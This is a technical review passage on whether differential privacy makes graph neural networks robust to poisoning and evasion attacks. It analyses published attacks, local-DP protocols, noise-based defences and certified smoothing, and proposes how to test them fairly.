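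A calculation specific to GAP gives a less extreme answer. If the 264 false edges lead to 264 different nodes, they change separate sums, and the overall shift has length √264 ≈ 16 instead of 264. Over two hops, the attacker can then move the result by at most √(2 × 264)/σ ≈ 23/σ standard deviations. Raising an error from 20% to 40% requires a shift of 0.59 standard deviations, because 20% and 40% of a normal distribution lie below −0.84 and −0.25. Noise of σ ≈ 39 would be enough to hold the error to 40%. This calculation treats each edge as directed, as GAP's analysis does. An attacker who aimed many edges at the same node could do more.

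Even at σ = 39, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation about ten times the length of a typical neighbour sum. GAP also gives its classifier each node's own features without this noise, so the model would rely on those and resist false edges because it had stopped using edges. An operator could get the same protection, without any noise, by training an ordinary network on the features alone. On ogbn-arxiv, that would lower accuracy from 67.8% to 55.2%.

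The numbers are more favourable for an attacker who injects a few nodes, if the operator has node-level DP that also covers the predictions.

| Injected nodes | Largest ε that keeps the error increase to a factor of two |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.069 |
| 27 (1% of Cora) | 0.026 |
| 135 (5% of Cora) | 0.0051 |

An ε of 0.14 is far less strict than 0.0026, but each unit now includes a node's features, label and edges, so the same ε requires more noise. Sajadmanesh and colleagues report that GAP beat the competing methods from about ε = 0.1 for edge-level privacy and ε = 1 for node-level privacy on a large Reddit graph. At those values of ε, the bound guarantees that the error less than doubles when an attacker changes six edges, but not when the attacker injects even one node.

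### What should carry over from images and tables

The surveys of trustworthy graph learning leave the relationship between privacy and robustness largely open. Dai and colleagues call for research on the connections among privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability, but do not ask whether DP protects accuracy. Varun, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, come closer to that question, writing that the effect of local DP on the robustness of GNNs "remains underexplored". Zhang and colleagues state that central and local DP are both "highly vulnerable to manipulation" by an attacker who inserts data. That is too broad for central DP, because a small enough ε limits the damage, but it fairly describes the guarantee at the privacy budgets most GNNs use.

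The verdicts in the following table are inferences from the definitions and from how GNNs work. They are predictions for experiments to test.

| Finding for images and tables | Inference for graphs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small ε limits the damage from a few poisoned records | Supported | The proof works for any data, if the unit of protection matches the attack and the guarantee covers the predictions |
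| Budgets in common use guarantee almost nothing | Supported, more strongly | Edge attacks make hundreds of changes, and one node affects many gradients |
| Clipping weakens poison that has unusually long gradients | Weakened | A node can do harm through its neighbours' gradients |
| DP in training does not cover evasion | Supported for node-level DP-SGD, weakened for GAP | GAP's noise also affects predictions |
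| Noise at prediction time can certify an answer | Supported | Noisy neighbour sums limit the effect of an edge as noisy pixels limit the effect of an altered image |
| A private model may resist attacks only because it fits the data less well | Supported | Strong noise can also make a GNN ignore its edges |
| Private training weakens backdoors | Undecided | A trigger made of nodes and edges also changes its neighbours' representations |
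| Noisy weights make evasion easier | Undecided | Changing edges differs from changing pixels |

The inference about clipping is weaker for graphs because an injected node doesn't need a label. An unlabeled node has no training example, so it has no gradient of its own to clip. It can still distort the examples of up to 110 other nodes in the two-layer case, and each of those gradients may have an ordinary length. Clipping would help against a fake node with a false label and a very long gradient.

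GAP would have to be changed to provide certificates, because it draws its noise once and stores the result, whereas a certificate requires many draws. Repeating the sums with fresh noise while keeping the classifier fixed could certify its predictions against false edges added after training. To cover edges added before training, the operator would have to retrain the classifier for every draw.

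Noisy weights could matter more or less for graphs than they do for images. In the linear model, an attacker gained by matching small changes in 784 pixels to the noise in the pixels' weights. Someone who adds an edge in Cora cannot make such fine adjustments, but can choose from about 2,700 papers the one whose features best exploit the noise. Averaging over many true neighbours would dilute the effect, while a paper with only one or two citations would have little protection. The effect therefore probably depends on the number of neighbours, and an experiment that reports only average accuracy could miss this.

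## What happens when locally private graph models are poisoned?

Two studies of graph neural networks under local DP, in which each user's device adds the noise, found different effects from fake users. In one, fake users numbering about 7% of the real users cut a model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, while in the other, fake users numbering 50% hardly changed accuracy.

### How a server learns from noisy features

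Suppose each user of a social network has a private vector of d features, and the server already knows who is linked to whom. A typical protocol has three steps:

1. Each device picks m of its d features at random and adds noise to them. It reports zero for the rest and multiplies the noisy values by d/m to make up for the features it left out.
2. The server replaces each user's vector with the average of the neighbours' vectors, and repeats this K times.
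3. The server trains a graph network on the averaged vectors and the known labels.

The noise leaves each report correct on average, so much of it cancels in the second step. Averaging over N neighbours reduces the typical error by a factor of √N, so having four neighbours only halves it. Repeating the step includes more distant users in the average, but too many repetitions make all the vectors alike.

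A fake user can send any value that the server has to accept, and this range is much wider than that of the true features because the noise must be able to hide any of them. At ε = 1, the piecewise mechanism turns a feature between −1 and 1 into a number between −4.1 and 4.1. Suppose a user has four honest neighbours whose true value is 0. A fifth, fake neighbour who skips the noise and sends 4.1 moves the average by 0.82. If the fake only claimed a value of 1 and let the device add noise, the average would move by 0.2. Local noise amplifies fake survey reports in the same way, but in a graph model the next round of averaging also passes the error on to other users.

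### Extreme reports from fake friends

*Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on this kind of protocol. The attacker knows the noise mechanism and its ε, but not the real users' features or labels, or the server's model. The attacker registers fake users and gets each target to accept one of them as a friend. Some fakes also link to one another at random, just often enough to keep the average number of links per user unchanged. All the fakes report on the same features, setting each at random to the highest or lowest permitted value, and each fake has a random label.

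By default, the attacker targets 9% of the nodes and creates 0.8 fake nodes per target. On Cora, the network of 2,708 papers, that means 244 targets and 195 fake nodes. He et al. tested the attack on six datasets with three noise mechanisms, three types of graph network and ε from 0.01 to 1. The table shows accuracy for a graph convolutional network with the piecewise mechanism at ε = 0.01.

| Dataset | Targets: before | Targets: after | All nodes: before | All nodes: after |
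|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.2% | 66.1% | 77.3% | 62.1% |
| Citeseer | 76.4% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| Pubmed | 81.4% | 74.3% | 79.1% | 74.3% |
| LastFM | 89.2% | 79.1% | 82.5% | 77.2% |
| Twitch | 61.2% | 58.4% | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Facebook | 89.1% | 81.2% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The largest drop was on LastFM with GraphSAGE, another type of graph network, where accuracy on the targets fell from 81.8% to 54.8%. The attack also made the models worse at predicting missing links.

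On Cora, most of the harm was to papers that the attacker had not targeted. A loss of 18 points on 9% of the papers would lower overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, but overall accuracy fell by 15.2 points. Up to about 1,200 papers are within two links of a fake, so bad values can spread widely. If all the fakes enter the training set, they also supply about one in eight of its labels, and those labels are random.

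### Does the damage grow as e^(−ε)?

The attack did more harm when privacy was stronger. In one comparison, the average loss of accuracy was 3% at ε = 1 and 8.4% at ε = 0.01. He and colleagues state that the expected damage is proportional to e^(−ε), but their own formula contradicts this. They define damage as the error that the attack adds to the nodes' representations, and derive an expected value of

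(1 + λq/(1 − λq)) · F · B² · K.

F is the number of fakes, B the largest permitted value, K the number of averaging steps, q the chance that two fakes are linked, and λ a weighting constant. The privacy budget ε affects the damage only through B. For small ε, B is about 4d/ε under the piecewise mechanism and about d/ε under the multi-bit mechanism with features between 0 and 1. The damage should therefore grow as 1/ε².

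The table compares the two predictions for the piecewise mechanism, before the device multiplies the value by d/m. The last column gives the standard deviation of an honest report when the true value is 0.

| ε | e^(−ε) | Largest permitted value | Its square, relative to ε = 1 | Typical error of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 40 | 96 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 400 | 9,600 | 230 |

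As ε falls from 1 to 0.01, the stated rule, e^(−ε), predicts 2.7 times as much damage, and the formula predicts 9,600 times as much. Under the square wave mechanism, B only about doubles, so no single rule fits all three mechanisms. The measured loss of accuracy grew by a factor of 2.8. This is close to the stated rule's 2.7, but probably by coincidence, because the rule concerns errors in the representations, and accuracy need not change in proportion to them.

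The noise in honest reports grows with the permitted range. An extreme report is 2.1 times the typical honest error at ε = 1 and 1.7 times at ε = 0.01, so stronger privacy does not make fake values stand out more from the noise. Under the multi-bit mechanism, honest devices also send only the highest or lowest value for each feature they report. At ε = 0.01 they choose between the two almost at random, as the fakes do. The extreme values alone are therefore unlikely to explain the damage.

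### High accuracy from almost useless features

The unattacked model assigned 77.3% of all Cora papers to the correct one of seven topics at ε = 0.01. It cannot have learned much from the features, because at this ε each device reports only one of Cora's 1,433 features, so the server receives about two reports per feature. Under the multi-bit mechanism, the chance of a high report is 50.25% if the feature is present and 49.75% if it is absent. Telling these probabilities apart would take tens of thousands of reports.

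The accuracy probably comes from the links and labels, to which this protocol adds no noise. Half of the papers are labelled for training, and papers in Cora tend to cite others on the same topic. Even random features can help a graph network use these links and labels, because they distinguish one paper from another. Repeated averaging mixes the features of nearby papers, so papers in the same cluster end up with similar vectors. The network can then learn from the labelled papers which vectors belong to which topic. On Twitch, which has two classes, the same method reached only 53.4%, perhaps because links there are only weakly related to users' classes.

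An ε of 0.01 is therefore less strict than it sounds, because it covers only features that the model hardly needs. The model's small need for features also suggests that the fakes did much of their damage through their links and random labels. Their shared feature may have contributed by giving papers on different topics the same strong signal. He and colleagues describe no test of this, such as one using fakes that had the same links and labels but reported ordinary noisy features.

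The shared feature should also make the attack easy to detect. On Cora at ε = 0.01, 195 fakes all report on one feature that would normally get about two reports. He et al. tried to find the fakes by comparing neighbours' features, looking for communities in the graph and clustering the feature vectors, but none of these worked well. They did not try counting the reports on each feature. An attacker could respond to such a count by spreading the fakes over many features, though by the paper's analysis that would weaken the attack.

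### Random fakes and flipped labels

Varun and colleagues attacked LPGNN, a protocol that protects labels as well as features. Each device may replace its label with a random one, and the server averages labels over neighbours to reduce the resulting errors. In one attack, the attacker attaches one fake node to each of the best-connected users and gives each fake node random features and a random label. In the other, the attacker changes the labels of the best-connected users to random wrong ones before the protocol starts.

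The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network with a feature budget of ε = 1 when the number of nodes involved in the attack is 10%, 30% and 50% of the number in the original graph. The last column is calculated as explained below.

| Dataset | Injected nodes | Flipped labels | Unharmed model, scored on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.2 / 76.9 / 75.7% | 67.9 / 52.4 / 38.3% | 68.1 / 53.9 / 39.7% |
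| PubMed | 78.2 / 78.3 / 79.1% | 72.1 / 58.3 / 44.5% | 71.5 / 58.0 / 44.6% |
| Facebook | 82.4 / 83.3 / 81.9% | 75.2 / 59.9 / 44.1% | 74.8 / 59.5 / 44.1% |
| LastFM | 72.4 / 74.0 / 72.8% | 65.3 / 50.0 / 36.0% | 65.3 / 51.2 / 37.0% |

Adding more random nodes made almost no difference. Varun and colleagues suggest that noise had already misled the model, so a little more randomness had limited effect. They report accuracy without an attack only at ε = 8 (79.9% on Cora), not at ε = 1, so the first 10% of injected nodes may have done some harm that the table cannot show.

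Label flipping seems far more effective, with accuracy falling roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels. But the model itself may have suffered very little. Varun and colleagues flipped labels across the whole graph and do not say that they restored the correct ones for testing. Suppose a model's true accuracy is A, and a share p of the test labels has changed to a random wrong class out of C classes. Its measured accuracy would be

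(1 − p) · A + p · (1 − A)/(C − 1).

The second term accounts for cases where the model's wrong answer happens to match the wrong label. The last column of the table applies this formula, using the accuracy with 10% injected nodes as A. All twelve results are within 1.5 percentage points of those Varun and colleagues reported. The apparent damage could therefore come almost entirely from marking correct answers as wrong. Repeating the test with clean test labels would show whether it does.

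The experiments do confirm that the model depends heavily on averaging. With 10% injected nodes, accuracy on Cora rose from 55.6% to 78.4% as the feature step size went from 0 to 16. This setting appears to be the number of times the server averages features over neighbours. Varun and colleagues conclude that it has no significant effect, but that is true only among the higher values.

### Why the two studies disagree

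The most likely explanation is that the attackers differed in strength.

| | *Devil's Hand* | Varun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes, relative to real nodes | about 7% | 10% to 50% |
| Fakes' features | Extreme values, all on the same features | Random |
| Where the fakes attach | One fake per target | One fake per well-connected user |
| Links between fakes | Yes | None described |
| Feature budget | ε = 0.01 by default | ε = 1 |
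| Noise and averaging for labels | No | Yes |

If fake users send random, independent data, their effects partly cancel out, as does the noise that honest users add. Attaching fake users to the best-connected real users is also a doubtful strategy. Varun and colleagues expected those well-connected users to spread the bad data widely, but they also have the most real neighbours to dilute it.

Strength may not be the whole explanation, because the protocols differ too. LPGNN averages labels, which could correct many of the fakes' random labels, while the protocol in *Devil's Hand* has no such step. Running both attacks on the same protocol at the same ε would separate these causes.

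Neither study shows whether privacy helped or hurt, because neither reports the same attack on a model trained without noise. *Devil's Hand* uses its non-private model only as a benchmark for clean accuracy. Varun and colleagues rely on earlier research for the effect of fake nodes on ordinary graph networks, but many of those earlier attackers chose their nodes' features and links carefully. Without noise, the random fakes in Varun and colleagues' study might still fail, and the fakes in *Devil's Hand* might do just as much damage, so neither result can be attributed to local DP.

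### Poisoned graph statistics

*Robustness of Locally Differentially Private Graph Analysis Against Poisoning* (Imola, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2022) compares private and non-private methods for a simple statistic. It studies how well a server can estimate each user's degree, or number of links, under poisoning. An advertiser might use degrees to choose influential users, so an attacker could want to raise their own degree or lower a rival's.

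In the basic protocol, one of the two users in each pair reports whether a link exists, using randomized response. Imola and colleagues compare malicious users who lie but let their devices add noise with ones who choose the final report themselves. Apart from the error due to honest noise, m users who only lie can shift an honest user's estimated degree by at most m. Users who bypass the noise can shift it by

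m · e^ε/(e^ε − 1),

which is about m/ε more when ε is small. With 40 malicious users, that is 42 links at ε = 3, 63 at ε = 1 and 420 at ε = 0.1. In a non-private version that compares the reports from both ends of each link, they can shift it by at most 40 at any time. For this task, local DP does make poisoning worse.

The result supports the idea that attackers who bypass the noise are stronger, but it does not transfer directly to *Devil's Hand*. The extra m/ε arises when all the malicious users push an estimate in the same direction. The fakes in *Devil's Hand* choose high or low values at random, so on average they don't shift the features.

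*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to graphs that change over time. The server receives noisy reports for a series of snapshots and estimates four statistics for each target: its degree, the number of triangles it belongs to, how densely its neighbours are linked, and its average distance from other nodes. In the main attack, paired fake users link to each other and to the same targets, so each of those targets gains a triangle. By default, 5% of users are fake and another 5% are targets.

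Three of the four datasets were real networks of internet routing, emails and mailing-list replies. Adding more fakes shifted the targets' statistics further. The shift mostly shrank as ε rose from 1 to about 4, then levelled off or grew again on some datasets. But the attack was also larger at low ε, because Liu and colleagues limit each fake's links to the average degree in the noisy graph, and strong noise raises that average by adding many false links. A real attacker could also hide more links in stronger noise, but the experiment does not show that a fixed number of fake links does more harm when privacy is stronger.

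Sending more fakes to later snapshots worked better than spreading them evenly or at random. This advantage comes partly from the measurement, because it gives later snapshots more weight and the attacker allocates fakes by the same weights.

Neither study of graph statistics trained a model, and damage to a statistic does not necessarily damage a classifier. If an attacker adds 50 links to a user's estimated degree, the estimate is wrong by 50, but a classifier's answer changes only if the false links move the user's representation across a decision boundary. A small change in degree can also change a label. In the five-node example, one false payment changed a fraudster's label but raised the fraudster's degree by only one.

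### Checking both ends of a link

Two users know about every link in a graph, so the server can check their reports against each other, which it can't do in a survey. Without noise, the server can count how often a user's reports disagree with those of others. Noise makes honest users disagree too, but at a predictable rate. If ρ is the chance that randomized response flips an answer, the first of two honest users reports "no link" and the second reports "link" with probability ρ(1 − ρ), whether or not the link exists.

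Imola and colleagues use this fact to catch malicious users. In their Facebook graph of 4,082 users, with ε = 1 and ρ = 27%, an honest user should answer "no link" about 800 times where the other person answers "link". A user who claims to be everyone's friend never answers "no link", so the server rejects its estimate for that user. Without the check, a user with no friends could appear to be linked to everyone.

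The check limits the damage, but attackers can still cause more error when privacy is stronger. When malicious users on the Facebook graph tried to inflate the degree of one of their own, they caused 112 times as much error at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 3, even with the check. Imola and colleagues protect honest users better by having each device also report its own degree with a little noise. The server uses this reported degree if it roughly agrees with the link reports, so other users can no longer alter it directly.

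*Trust-But-Verify* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to graph networks with a defence called VERITAS. Each user rates every other user from 0 (no link) to 5 (trusted neighbour), and the user's device randomizes the ratings. The server keeps a link only if both users' ratings of each other are above zero. It also removes users who rate others much more highly than others rate them, assuming that fake users will claim full trust while honest users distrust them. With fake users equal to 1% of the nodes, a GraphSAGE model reached 75.7% on Cora with VERITAS and 69.2% without it. The gain on the other three datasets was about 4 to 5 percentage points.

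Much of this gain may come from reducing the privacy noise rather than from removing fakes. At the default link budget of ε = 5, the noise gives each Cora paper about 88 false neighbours in its own ratings, compared with about four true ones. Requiring both papers to agree on a link leaves about three false neighbours, which should improve the model even without an attack. VERITAS also reduces the noise in the features, while the undefended model does not. He and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they left out the stage that removes fakes, but that stage also includes the agreement rule. They don't report either model's accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from noise reduction alone.

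Removing fakes by their ratings may be harder than the theory suggests. The server averages the difference in ratings over everyone whom either side reports as a neighbour. On Cora, that includes about 170 false neighbours, whose random ratings can easily hide the pattern among a fake's few real links. The theoretical analysis omits these false neighbours. The attack in the experiments also seems not to have been adapted to the defence. A fake that gave its targets low ratings would no longer show the difference the server looks for.

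## Does noise inside a graph model protect it, and how would one test it fairly?

Two defences that add Gaussian noise inside the network provide the closest evidence on how noise added by a trusted server affects attacks on graph models. One takes its noise formula from differential privacy, and the other makes no privacy claim. Both did well under standard attacks, but neither gives the training records any formal protection.

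### Noise of several strengths

In *Mitigating Emergent Robustness Degradation While Scaling Graph Learning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented DRAGON, a defence against attackers who inject fake nodes. Its first part learns which edges are plausible by hiding some of the graph's edges and predicting them, then removes implausible edges from an attacked graph. Its second part is a graph network whose layers each contain several "experts". Each expert adds Gaussian noise of a different size to the nodes' hidden features, and a small gating network picks the experts for each node. On Cora, DRAGON used ten experts, with the largest noise ten times the smallest.

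The attacker added nodes after training, so these were evasion attacks. In the main experiment, the attacker chose the fake nodes' features with the fast gradient sign method, using a graph convolutional network (GCN) as a stand-in for the real model. The strongest attack on Cora added 675 fake nodes, each with up to 20 edges, to 2,680 real ones. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the strongest one. The last column shows results for an adversarially trained graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

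| Graph | Undefended GCN | DRAGON | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.2% / 12.4% | 84.1% / 83.3% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Citeseer | 71.6% / 21.0% | 75.9% / 75.3% | 69.6% / 68.8% |
| Flickr | 47.1% / 9.1% | 52.7% / 48.8% | 44.2% / 42.4% |
| Reddit | 95.6% / 88.6% | 96.2% / 95.8% | 95.4% / 95.2% |
| AMiner | 63.4% / 24.5% | 64.3% / 49.7% | 63.9% / 61.1% |

DRAGON lost almost no accuracy on three of the five graphs. On AMiner, adversarial training did much better than DRAGON, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to that graph's short feature vectors, with 100 numbers compared with 602 on Reddit. The paper gives DRAGON's accuracy on AMiner as 49.7% in one table and 39.7% in another.

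They also removed each part in turn. These are the accuracies under the strongest attack:

| Parts in use | Cora | Citeseer | Flickr | AMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.2% | 69.6% | 24.9% | 23.8% |
| Edge removal only | 76.1% | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.1% |
| Noisy experts only | 83.0% | 75.0% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Both | 83.3% | 75.3% | 48.8% | 39.7% |

Except on AMiner, the noisy experts provided most of the protection. The comparison included no experts without noise, so it cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the experts. But the noise itself seems to help, because in another test, where each model had a single noise level and no choice of experts, models with more noise lost less accuracy under attack. They were also less accurate on the clean graph.

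The privacy theory adds little to this evidence. DRAGON uses PixelDP's condition, under which a prediction cannot change if the top class leads by a large enough factor. The proof assumes that the network satisfies (ε, δ)-DP when an attack moves a node's hidden features by a distance of at most 1, but nothing in the network enforces that limit. On Cora, a fake node's feature vector can have a length of about 16. The gating network also receives the features before the experts add their noise. Yuan and colleagues report neither a value of ε nor the share of predictions that meet the condition.

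Even a valid proof would cover only changes to hidden features at prediction time, as PixelDP covers changes to pixels. DRAGON learns its weights from ordinary gradients, without clipping them or tracking privacy loss, so it provides no DP guarantee for training records.

### Noise without a privacy claim

NoisyGNN is simpler. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise to a network's hidden layers during training and prediction, and choose its size by accuracy on validation data. For a two-layer GCN, they prove that changing the edge table by an amount Δ moves the distribution of the noisy output by at most

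2 · (‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖X‖ · Δ)² / β,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, X holds the features and β is the variance of the noise. The bound measures movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Doubling β halves the bound, and doubling the attack quadruples it.

This is close to the mathematics of DP, and the proof uses the Rényi divergence, on which many privacy accountants rely. But unlike DP, NoisyGNN doesn't limit the signal that the noise has to hide. If training doubles the weights in both layers, the bound grows sixteenfold, so a network can learn weights large enough to make noise of a fixed size negligible. GAP prevents this by scaling every vector to length 1 before adding noise. The NoisyGNN bound also treats the weights as given, although the operator may have trained them on poisoned edges.

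The proof also has a gap, because it covers noise added to the network's final output, while the method adds noise to a hidden layer. If a later layer combines neighbours again, the false edges affect the computation a second time, after the noise is added, and the proof does not cover this.

Ennadir and colleagues tested the defence against Metattack, which changed 5% or 10% of the edges. PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, has no node features.

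| Graph | NoisyGCN: clean | 5% of edges | 10% of edges | Best other defence at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.2% | 81.2% | 74.5% | 76.7% |
| CiteSeer | 71.9% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| PubMed | 85.0% | 81.8% | 73.3% | 84.1% |
| PolBlogs | 95.2% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 84.8% |

NoisyGCN kept its clean accuracy high and resisted the smaller attack well on the citation graphs. When the attacker changed 10% of the edges, its accuracy was about 11 points below that of the best defence on two of the four graphs. It did better on Cora against two other attacks that also changed 10% of the edges, with 73.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 80.5% under DICE. On ogbn-arxiv, where the attacker altered features instead of edges, its accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.9%.

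Noise also helped when they added it to other defences. With 25% of Cora's edges changed, it raised the accuracy of GNNGuard, which filters edges between dissimilar nodes, from 69.5% to 72.4%. But *DSGNN* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of noise injection "unstable" and reports higher average accuracy with a network that processes changes to edges and features separately.

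### The missing test

*A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2023) examines both membership inference and attacks on accuracy. It includes DP-SGD as a baseline when comparing privacy on clean graphs, but not in its main table of accuracy under Metattack and Nettack. On PubMed, DP-SGD reduced the success score of membership inference from 75.1% to 56.3%, where 50% is guessing, and reduced the model's accuracy from 79.9% to 69.3%. The results for Cora and Citeseer are identical to the last decimal, so one set may be a copying error.

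In a further comparison on attacked graphs, Dai and colleagues include "the most effective" privacy methods, which they don't name, and report that these classified poorly. DP-SGD may have been one of them on PubMed, where it protected membership better than the other baselines. But its accuracy there was already ten points below the ordinary network's before any attack, so poor accuracy under attack would not show that the attack had harmed it more than the ordinary network. They also give no ε for their DP-SGD baseline.

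Their own method resists both attacks. It adds noise of a learned size to each node's features and randomly drops neighbours that seem uninformative. Under a Metattack that changed 20% of Cora, it kept 71.1% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for a GCN. On the clean graph, it cut the membership inference score from 90.6% to 57.4%. The drop in that score is evidence about one privacy attack, not a DP guarantee. The same study found that graph networks built for robustness generally failed to protect membership.

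No published study seems to have run Nettack, Metattack or node injection against GAP, node-level DP-SGD or their successors. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests a method called ProGAP under Metattack, but that method cleans the graph before training and is unrelated to the differentially private successor of GAP with the same name.

Researchers have mostly studied privacy and attacks on accuracy separately. *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adapts DP-SGD to graph models to keep an attacker from recovering private data, and lists graph cleaning, adversarial training and certificates as the defences against attacks on accuracy. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, likewise discusses GAP as a way to protect private links.

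### Certificates from random edges

Adding noise to the edges themselves can make it possible to prove that a prediction will not change. Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann adapted randomized smoothing to graphs in 2020. The operator makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with one probability and adding each absent edge with another, then takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on the copies. The second probability has to be tiny because a graph has far more absent edges than existing ones.

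Suppose the operator makes noisy copies of a graph by deleting existing edges with probability 0.6 and adding absent ones with probability 0.001. If an attacker adds one edge, copies of the attacked graph lack it 60% of the time, while copies of the clean graph lack it 99.9% of the time. Any particular copy without the edge is therefore 0.999/0.6 = 1.665 times as likely under the clean graph. Suppose class A wins 90% of the votes on the clean graph. In the worst case, all those votes come from copies without the edge, and class A's share falls to 0.90/1.665 = 54%, which is still a majority. A second false edge could reduce it to 32%.

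Deleting a true edge does less harm here, because the operator deletes most edges anyway. Each deletion multiplies the other classes' combined share by at most 1.665. A share of 10% can therefore grow to at most 16.7% after one deletion, 27.7% after two and 46.2% after three, so it cannot pass one half before the fourth. The following limits ignore the error from estimating the shares with a finite number of copies.

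| Share of votes for the winning class | Added edges certified | Deleted edges certified |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 99% | 1 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 12 |

These numbers apply separately, and covering an attacker who does both would require a joint calculation. They are far smaller than the 264 edges that make up 5% of Cora, though they hold wherever in the graph the attacker makes the changes. The noise is also severe, since a random copy of Cora keeps about 2,100 true edges and gains about 3,700 false ones, and the model's predictions have to stay consistent despite this.

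Ennadir and colleagues used this method to compare an ordinary GCN with NoisyGCN on Cora and CiteSeer, and certified more correct predictions for NoisyGCN. Training with noise in the hidden layers seems to prepare a network for random edges, but the certificate comes from the random edges.

To cover poisoning as well, the operator would have to train a new model on each random copy. The limits in the table would then apply to edges that the attacker changed before training, but this would take thousands of training runs on mostly false edges. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data avoids the need for noise with images, but one injected node can link to every part of a graph. The operator would therefore have to delete the edges between parts, which would remove much of the information that makes a graph useful.

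Flipping edges at random is also a form of randomized response, so a single noisy copy of the graph satisfies edge-level DP. The largest ratio between the probabilities is 0.4/0.001 = 400, so ε = ln 400 ≈ 6. Group privacy at ε = 6 would certify nothing for a class with 90% of the votes. The certificate does better because it uses the two flip probabilities separately instead of the worst ratio for both.

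Private methods and certificates also differ in how often they draw noise. A private method draws noise a limited number of times and counts every use of the true edges towards its privacy loss. Computing a certificate takes a thousand or more copies of the true graph, each with fresh noise, for a total privacy loss of ε ≈ 6,000 by the simplest accounting. A model can therefore give certified predictions while providing almost no privacy for the edges.

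### Defences that failed against prepared attackers

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) give good reason to distrust results from standard attacks. They sorted 49 published graph defences into categories, chose seven well-known ones that covered the main approaches, and designed attacks for each. One of the seven, RGCN, resembles the noise defences because it represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed vector and samples from that distribution during training.

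They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed edges. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, since an operator whose model does worse than that should discard the graph. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence reduced measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences were less robust than a carefully tuned GCN with no defence, and most of the rest were about as robust.

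SVD-GCN suffered most. It replaces the edge table with a simpler approximation, which filters out the changes that Nettack usually makes. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated which false edges would survive the filter and restricted the attack to those. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora ML, a dataset related to Cora, then reduced accuracy to below 24%. The same type of defence ranks first on PolBlogs in the NoisyGNN results, so rankings under standard attacks can be badly misleading.

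Neither noise defence has passed a comparable test. Ennadir and colleagues describe no attack that takes their noise into account. Yuan and colleagues report about 80% accuracy on Cora under two published adaptive attacks, compared with about 75% for an undefended model, but they describe no attack built for DRAGON. They say the edge-removal step has no usable gradient, which makes such an attack hard to optimize. The lack of a usable gradient is a warning sign of gradient masking. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend that the attacker replace such a step with a smooth approximation while searching for harmful edges, then test those edges on the complete defence.

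An adaptive attack need not take long to develop. Breaking the defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes took about half an hour of work, and breaking SVD-GCN took three days.

### Test nodes the model has already seen

The timing of the attack can also make a result meaningless. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that in a transductive task, where the training graph already contains the test nodes, a model can resist evasion perfectly by memorizing that graph and ignoring any edges an attacker adds after training. Such a model loses no clean accuracy and solves the min-max problem of adversarial training optimally, but it has learned nothing that would help with a new graph. *EvA* (2025), which presents an evolutionary attack on graphs, also warns that this setting gives a false sense of robustness.

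This flaw would make GAP look robust. GAP predicts from stored neighbour sums, so edges added after it computes those sums would have no effect, even with the noise set to zero. A fair test would either poison the edges before GAP computes the sums or use a separate graph for the predictions.

### Building a fair test

An experiment on GAP or node-level DP-SGD needs several models for comparison, because noise, clipping and reduced fit can all look like robustness.

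| Model to compare with the private one | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN, carefully tuned | Would an operator gain by switching? |
| Ordinary GNN with the same clean accuracy | Does private training do more than reduce fit? |
| Same clipping and edge limits, no noise | What does the noise add? |
| Same noise, no clipping | What does the clipping add? |
| Network trained on features alone | Does the private model still use the graph? |

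GAP's counterpart to clipping is scaling each vector to length 1. The private and ordinary networks should have the same design and size, because *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that design and size both affect robustness.

Reporting only the drop in accuracy would favour the private model. On ogbn-arxiv, the one-layer private network had 62.9% accuracy and the ordinary one had 67.8%. If an attack lowered the private network's accuracy by two points and the ordinary network's by six, the private network would have lost a third as much but would still be slightly less accurate, at 60.9% against 61.8%.

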